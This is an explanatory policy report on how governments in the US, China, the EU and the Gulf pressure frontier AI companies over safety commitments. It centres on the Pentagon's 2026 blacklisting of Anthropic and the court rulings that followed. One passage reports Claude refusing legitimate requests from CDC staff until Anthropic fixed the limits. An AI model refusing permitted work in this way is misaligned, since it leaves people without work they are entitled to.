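# How state leverage over frontier AI companies differs across political systems

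## What state leverage and safety commitments are

State leverage over an AI company is a government's ability to change what the company does by controlling something the company needs or fears losing. Examples include a defence contract, an export licence, a supply of advanced chips, access to a large market, and a founder's freedom to travel. Governments have long had such leverage over banks, oil companies and telephone networks. They began using it on AI developers in 2025 and 2026, as the strongest models acquired obvious military and cyber uses. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, dates the shift to the first half of 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with the developer Anthropic over military use of its models and the US government began supervising the release of new models.

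*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) divides a state's means of leverage into political, economic and technical. A government can order audits, ban a product, levy fines, restrict exports, or cut a company off from public electricity, cloud capacity or chips. It can also offer subsidies, lenient rules or priority access to scarce hardware, which give it leverage because it can withdraw them once a company relies on them. Companies have leverage over states too. They lobby, threaten to move abroad and keep the workings of their models secret, and a state that relies on a company's products hurts itself when it carries out a threat against that company.

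A frontier AI company develops models at or near the highest current capability, a loose boundary that moves every few months. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades nine such companies. Five belong to American groups (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) and one, Mistral, is French. The index includes no Gulf developer.

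### Three kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a promise, voluntary or required by law, that limits how a company develops, tests or releases a model, or how others use it. Enforcement is state action that makes a company keep such a promise, and an override is state action that makes a company drop or break one.

Some commitments are use restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a developer's model. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon, for example, ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. A use restriction binds the customer, so when the customer is a government, the restriction limits the same body that has leverage over the company. Companies also loosen these terms for their own reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications, and the Future of Life Institute records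 that all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships.

A promise to test or withhold a dangerous model restricts the developer that makes it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to withholding any model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if the company has no plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. The commitment therefore depends heavily on how a few executives interpret words like "sufficiently", and outsiders learn of the test results mostly from the company.

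Disclosure duties, which require a company to publish its safety plans or report accidents to the authorities, are the mildest of the three and the ones legislators have most readily written into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025), and the EU also has reporting duties. SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a Californian company that promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model and then releases it may break the law. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance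 Framework to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements.

### The Seoul commitments as a yardstick

Companies from all four systems (the United States, China, the EU and the Gulf monarchies) have signed the same text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen signatories. Four more joined on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

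The signatories of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable", and to set out in advance what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not bring the risk back under the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They agreed to publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

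The Seoul text gives governments a modest role. Companies were to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where they are headquartered. They were also to share with these actors the details they could not make public. The text sets no penalties and appoints nobody to judge compliance. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. The text also contains few restrictions on use. Signatories agreed to report which uses of a model are appropriate and which are not, but they are not obliged to refuse any customer. The text is therefore a fair standard for judging promises to withhold and to disclose, but it is little help in disputes over what an army may do with a model it has bought.

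The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which included twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories by December 2025.

| Home of the company | Signatories | Framework published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | All except Inflection AI and IBM, which only summarised its existing practices |
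| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | None |
| European Union | Mistral AI | None |
| Gulf (United Arab Emirates) | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | G42 |
| Elsewhere | Cohere (Canada), Naver and Samsung (South Korea) | Cohere and Naver; Samsung's covers only AI that runs on devices |

Half a year later, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, by then called Z.ai. Chinese companies have made comparable promises at home, though their record looks bad by this measure. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, which included a pledge to assess their models before release. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul text, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but Zhang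 and colleagues note that it did not publish the results.

The fact that a company has published a safety framework shows little about the framework's quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores. The main weakness was the discretion companies kept for themselves. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for the decisions that would hurt them, above all pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better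 or worse than its documents. But a regulator who wants to hold a company to its commitments has to start with their wording.

The companies' commitments have also weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic made a larger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had served as a model for the other companies. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy bound Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of what other companies do from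 those it recommends to the whole industry. It sets public goals that it says are not "hard commitments", and it will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had turned out too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Second, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protection of model weights (the files that hold a trained model) against the most capable state hackers. Third, the company had hoped that governments would step in once the dangers became visible, but the US federal government had not. An executive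 told *TIME*, in remarks relayed by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and members of its review panel complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

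Yet a promise to withhold changed what OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power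 needed for the monitored work. As far as the company's account shows, no government had ordered any of this. While following its framework, OpenAI was also rewriting it, on the ground that rules drafted largely in December 2023 no longer suited models that can hack on their own.

### When a company yields

The Astra case puts a price on a promise: delay, plus a fifth more computing on part of the work. A company weighs costs like these against what a government can do to it. A simple inequality captures the choice. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. The company yields when

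p × L × (1 − r) > V

Here p is the company's own estimate of the chance that the government carries out its threat, and L is the loss if it does. The share of that loss that a court or another remedy restores in time to be useful is r, and V is what the commitment is worth to the company.

In an invented example, a government threatens to shut a developer out of business worth $10 billion unless it drops a use restriction. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will carry out the threat, and expects the courts to restore 40% of the loss. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or $3 billion. If it values the restriction at $2 billion, counting its reputation, the loyalty of its staff and the harm it doesn't want to contribute to, it drops the restriction. If it instead expects faster courts to restore 70%, its expected loss falls to $1.5 billion and it keeps the restriction,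 though neither the threat nor the developer's principles have changed.

The same condition applies when the government wants a company to keep a promise. V is then what the company would gain by getting out of it, such as an earlier release or a cheaper training run, and the company keeps the promise when the expected loss is greater than that gain. The expected loss doesn't depend on which way the government is pushing, so a power strong enough to make a reluctant company withhold a dangerous model is also strong enough to make a cautious one release it, unless some rule or reviewer limits the power to the first purpose.

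Under SB 53, the threat of fines is weak even when the government wants to enforce the law. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Even if the full fine were certain, it would outweigh only breaches worth less than $1 million to the company, and a few weeks' head start on a leading model is worth far more. Any force the law has must come mainly from bad publicity, lawsuits, and employees who do not want to work for a company that breaks the law.

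Competition lowers V because a company that restrains itself while its rivals do not loses customers without making the world much safer. The restraint is then worth less to the company, and a smaller threat is enough to make the company abandon it. Anthropic's complaint about rivals and OpenAI's clause on adjusting its requirements both follow this reasoning. Enforcement against every company at once would have the opposite effect, which is one reason developers who favour safety rules tend to ask governments for them.

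The inequality simplifies by treating the company as a single decision-maker that cares only about expected losses. A company that faces ruin may give in to a threat even when the expected loss is small. If the government threatens a founder's liberty, the founder may accept terms the shareholders would refuse. A company may also hold out longer than the inequality implies, because giving in once would show the government that threats work.

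Most of the inputs to the inequality come from four questions about each power: who can use it, how fast it works, whether it can be undone, and who can review it. A threat that one official can carry out alone is easier to believe than one that needs a vote. A measure that takes effect overnight does its damage before a judge can review it. An agency can return a suspended licence, but a company that has handed over its model weights cannot make them secret again. A court that may overrule the government raises r, provided it rules in time. The answers to these questions depend heavily on the political system.

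### Who decides and who reviews

In the United States, power over AI companies is concentrated in the executive branch but widely contested. The President can direct federal agencies, the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) chooses its suppliers, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Independent courts can block any of them, but they don't always agree. In spring 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco stopped the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend them, as Fried recounts. Congress can change the law but has passed no general AI statute, and states have passed laws of their own. A December 2025 executive order targeted those laws, but generally only an act of Congress can override them. The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the cloud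 computing, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips.

In China the Communist Party sets the direction and state agencies carry it out. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the main checkpoint, which requires providers of public-facing generative models that could sway public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release. A standards committee, TC260, writes the technical details. A company can sue an agency under China's administrative litigation law, but the courts work under Party leadership and cannot strike down a national regulation, so a developer's realistic remedy is to negotiate. The leading companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised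 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai for leaving existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes on the scale of humanity, entirely to government guidance. If they are right, these companies have little independent commitment for the state to override, and enforcement depends on what the state chooses to demand.

The European Union spreads its authority more widely. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt the laws. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks, and the Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decisions. Defence and national security stay with the member states, so the EU has no counterpart to the Pentagon as a customer. It also has few frontier companies. Mistral, in Paris, is the only European signatory of the Seoul text, and it received the lowest overall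 grade of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, below several developers that face far lighter rules. The Commission's leverage therefore falls mostly on American companies that want to sell in Europe, and they can stay out of the European market if they are willing to lose those sales.

The Gulf monarchies, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have the fewest people between a decision and its execution. Ruling families control the government, the sovereign wealth funds and the main AI companies. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs the developer G42, and a government research body, the Technology Innovation Institute, makes the Falcon models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, launched the AI company Humain in 2025. The state can make demands of such companies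 through their boards, without a public threat. Neither country has an elected legislature that can block the ruler. Companies can bring some claims against government bodies. In Saudi Arabia these go before the Board of Grievances, which has no jurisdiction over what the law calls acts of sovereignty.

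## Government contracts and blacklisting

A customer has power over a supplier when the supplier would suffer more than the customer if they stopped doing business. A supplier that earns much of its income from one buyer is vulnerable, especially if it has spent heavily on approvals or products that nobody else needs. The buyer is vulnerable too if it cannot easily replace the supplier. A defence ministry has more power than an ordinary customer because it can also influence what others buy. If it forbids its contractors from using a product, the supplier loses their business as well, and companies that hope for military work may drop the product as a precaution.

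American agencies normally end a relationship with a supplier by letting the contract lapse, or by ending it early and paying for the work done. For misconduct, they can debar a supplier from federal work after giving notice and hearing its answer. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, it instead turned to a rarely used supply-chain law and tried to stop all use of the company's models at once, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

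### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's work as a military supplier, based on facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The company went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

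Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for its commercial customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no direct way to enforce these two limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To change anything, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving it. This testing also lets the Pentagon use its power as a buyer to promote safety, since a model that fails gets no military business.

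The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer use the service in any way the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy would forbid it.

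Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged a series of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. Amodei argued on technical grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

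An incident abroad made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Press reports in the court file identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

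When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

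At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation in another post and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin wrote in an earlier ruling in the case (Northern District of California, 2026) that, under these measures, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor.

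On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. Michael's four-page memorandum, dated the day before, gave the reasons. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The company received the determination itself, with its supporting material, on 19 March, according to Anthropic's (2026) appeal brief.

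Civilian agencies had moved faster than the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's post, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything "ASAP". More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

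### What the threat was worth

The sums in the court record provide rough numbers for the condition for yielding set out earlier, p × L × (1 − r) > V. Suppose the Pentagon had threatened only to end the July agreement, Anthropic was certain it would do so, and no court could help. Then p is 1, r is 0 and L is at most $200 million, so Anthropic would have yielded only if it valued its two restrictions at less than $200 million. Its repeated offers to help with a handover suggest that it was ready to accept this loss.

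The blacklist was a much bigger threat. An Anthropic declaration estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, the threatened loss was ten times the agreement's ceiling and twenty times its average yearly value. Almost all of the additional loss would have come from customers other than the Pentagon.

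Anthropic refused anyway, but this alone does not show that it valued the restrictions at $2 billion. If it saw an even chance that the government would follow through, and expected the courts to restore 60 percent of the loss, its expected loss was 0.5 × $2 billion × 0.4, or $0.4 billion. Both of those expectations are hypothetical, and Anthropic's real ones are unknown. The company's estimate of the damage also calls for some caution, because a plaintiff seeking an emergency order has an incentive to give a high figure. The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after a court had stopped the measures.

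Anthropic recovered part of its loss quickly. On 26 March, 27 days after the first post, Lin blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and one of the two designations. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported from a court filing that the administration then removed the labels and cleared the way for government staff and contractors to go on using Claude. The ban on all commercial dealings was the widest threat but had the weakest legal basis, as the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic has so far recovered almost nothing of what it lost through its exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

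### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic had to litigate in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from a defence act for fiscal 2011. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The two sections are similar, but a few differences in wording proved very important.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
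|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the government may protect | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Advance notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Yes, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security interest |
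| Which court reviews it | Federal district courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), on a petition within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

In August Lin made the March block on the § 3252 designation permanent and gave several independent reasons. The statute targets covert acts by hostile parties, and a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.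 The government had also changed its rationale. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When the company showed that it could not, the government instead cited the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution. In his memorandum, Michael attributed the rise in Anthropic's "risk level" partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation for protected speech. The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concern. It also gave Anthropic no chance to respond before applying the label, although the D.C. Circuit had ruled nine days earlier, in a case about the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, that the government must normally give a company that chance before applying such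 a label. Under Lin's order, the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude.

In Anthropic's other case, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. As MeriTalk quotes the order, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, the day after the two posts. The order did not settle who was right, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. But their reasoning would apply to almost any supplier in almost any war, so a company that refuses military terms can expect little interim relief from this court in wartime, when the military most wants it to give way.

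The judges disagreed at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the worry that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

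Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Rao, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). His argument starts from the statute's broad wording, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and thereby "deny" the customer some of its functions. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from performing tasks government users requested. Katsas accepted that the company acts "with noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case, because the Pentagon has to install new versions and Anthropic shapes each of them in training. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than study every contractor's use of Claude.

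The majority also rejected the remaining objections. It held that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March, answered them, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part.

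Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson, in dissent, interpreted "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so read it as covering only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. On that reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

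The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, whose wording is narrower than that of the statute the majority applied. But the courts do disagree about the government's motive, and the difference in wording cannot explain that. The timing supports the majority, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government acted only when the company refused the clause. The government's own documents support Lin. She also judged the designation together with the president's post and the ban on commercial dealings, where the hostility was plainest, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

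The majority's reasoning could reach beyond use restrictions. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, a developer's ordinary safeguards could expose it to the same finding. In one episode the government relied on, Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious. An agency head would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The Pentagon met that requirement in Anthropic's case with very little explanation.

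Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a narrower purpose. On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major reversals of pro-government rulings since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold in another court.

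Meanwhile, contractors still may not use Claude on Pentagon work, although civilian agencies may use it. Some contractors will go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### Elected officials or vendors

The lawsuits reflect a disagreement about who should limit an army's use of AI. The government argues that voters choose a president, Congress passes laws, and an unelected company should not add its own rules. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of mission-critical technology that takes the business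 and "reserves control over lawful military uses". Critics of the administration can share this worry. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the practice "reverse regulation" and urges hesitation when private firms set the rules on questions as basic as privacy and national security.

The Pentagon also had a practical fear that a commander under attack might have to wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A supplier could also plausibly withdraw a service from an army. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of its services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians.

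Anthropic replies that it never asked to run operations. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and described the two limits as a judgement about what current AI can safely do. Manufacturers often attach conditions to their products, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers, whose support the government would normally count on, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

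The argument that elected officials should decide is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason for telling a maker of customer-service chatbots to stop using Claude. Thayer himself holds that a company may decline the government's business, but that choice is only meaningful if declining does not bring a punishment larger than losing the contract.

Limiting a contract to "lawful" uses also restricts the Pentagon less than it might appear to. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main safeguard is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Secretary can rewrite it. A clause that allows every lawful use therefore leaves part of the limit under the control of the official it is supposed to restrain. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that either imposes the two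 restrictions or permits what they would forbid, but it had not done so as of early December 2026.

### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was correct. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it already had replacements for Anthropic under contract. None of the later contracts on classified use is public in full, so the account below relies on the companies' summaries and press reports.

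OpenAI announced its deal for classified systems within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and said that it shared Anthropic's two concerns, but it addressed them differently. OpenAI says the contract refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also kept the models in the cloud, where its own safety filters run, and assigned engineers with security clearances to the work. After criticism, it added wording in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was a competitor writing at a difficult time for Anthropic.

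Anthropic's terms would have forbidden certain uses even if the law allowed them. OpenAI's terms mostly restate the law, so they would stop forbidding a use if a change in law or policy allowed it, unless the contract freezes the older version. However, OpenAI controls its own cloud, which gives it a technical check that Anthropic lacked for installed models. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would use that check against a determined military customer, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, doing so might count as a supply-chain risk.

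xAI, Elon Musk's company, reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February 2026 without asking for limits of its own. Google's Gemini had been the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025. According to press reports, Google agreed in spring 2026 to classified use for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly says that the system should not serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. If those reports are right, Google put Anthropic's two concerns on paper and gave up any say over how the Pentagon applies them. In May the Pentagon announced further agreements for its classified networks, with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

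These deals weakened Anthropic's position, because a refusal hurts the Pentagon less when several rivals can do the work. But the government's conduct suggests that it did not see the models as fully interchangeable. In April, while the § 4713 exclusion was in force, White House officials held talks with Anthropic about its new model Mythos, which is strong in cybersecurity. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use it.

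### State buyers in China, Europe and the Gulf

In China the state buys AI from companies that it also licenses and polices, so the threat of a lost contract adds little to its power over them. The Central Military Commission sets the rules for military purchasing, which the general procurement law does not cover. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military for 2023 and 2024, and found that many of the winners were private companies and universities outside the traditional arms industry. Procurement notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek's models, according to press reports.

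A Chinese developer that publishes its models has few ways to refuse military use. DeepSeek's early licence forbade it, but since January 2025 the company has released its main models under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict use. Anyone can download them, so the army can run them on its own computers without a contract, and DeepSeek would not know what it did with them. There is no public record of a Chinese frontier company rejecting a military request or losing state business over a safety commitment. Such disputes may never happen, or the parties may settle them in private, and it is impossible to tell which from the published tenders.

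European governments are smaller customers, and the best-documented case is French. In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to the company's models. The ministry runs the models on infrastructure under French control, so a foreign supplier or government cannot switch them off, which was the danger that worried Michael. The ministry has not published the price or any restrictions on use. Mistral has no known equivalent of Anthropic's two limits, and it was already developing AI for defence with Helsing, a German arms company. The agreement therefore shows how a state can secure its supply, but not whether France would punish a supplier that refused its demands.

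Legal review and a lack of substitutes would make an American-style blacklist harder in Europe. EU defence procurement rules let a ministry reject a bidder it considers a security risk, even on secret evidence, but they normally require it to wait at least ten days before signing the contract so that a losing bidder can ask an independent body to review the decision. Member states can escape these rules by invoking their essential security interests, and it is unknown how a court would treat an AI company in that case. If France cut off Mistral, it would have to rely on American or Chinese models, which is what the agreement was meant to avoid. The EU's AI Act would help neither side because it exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

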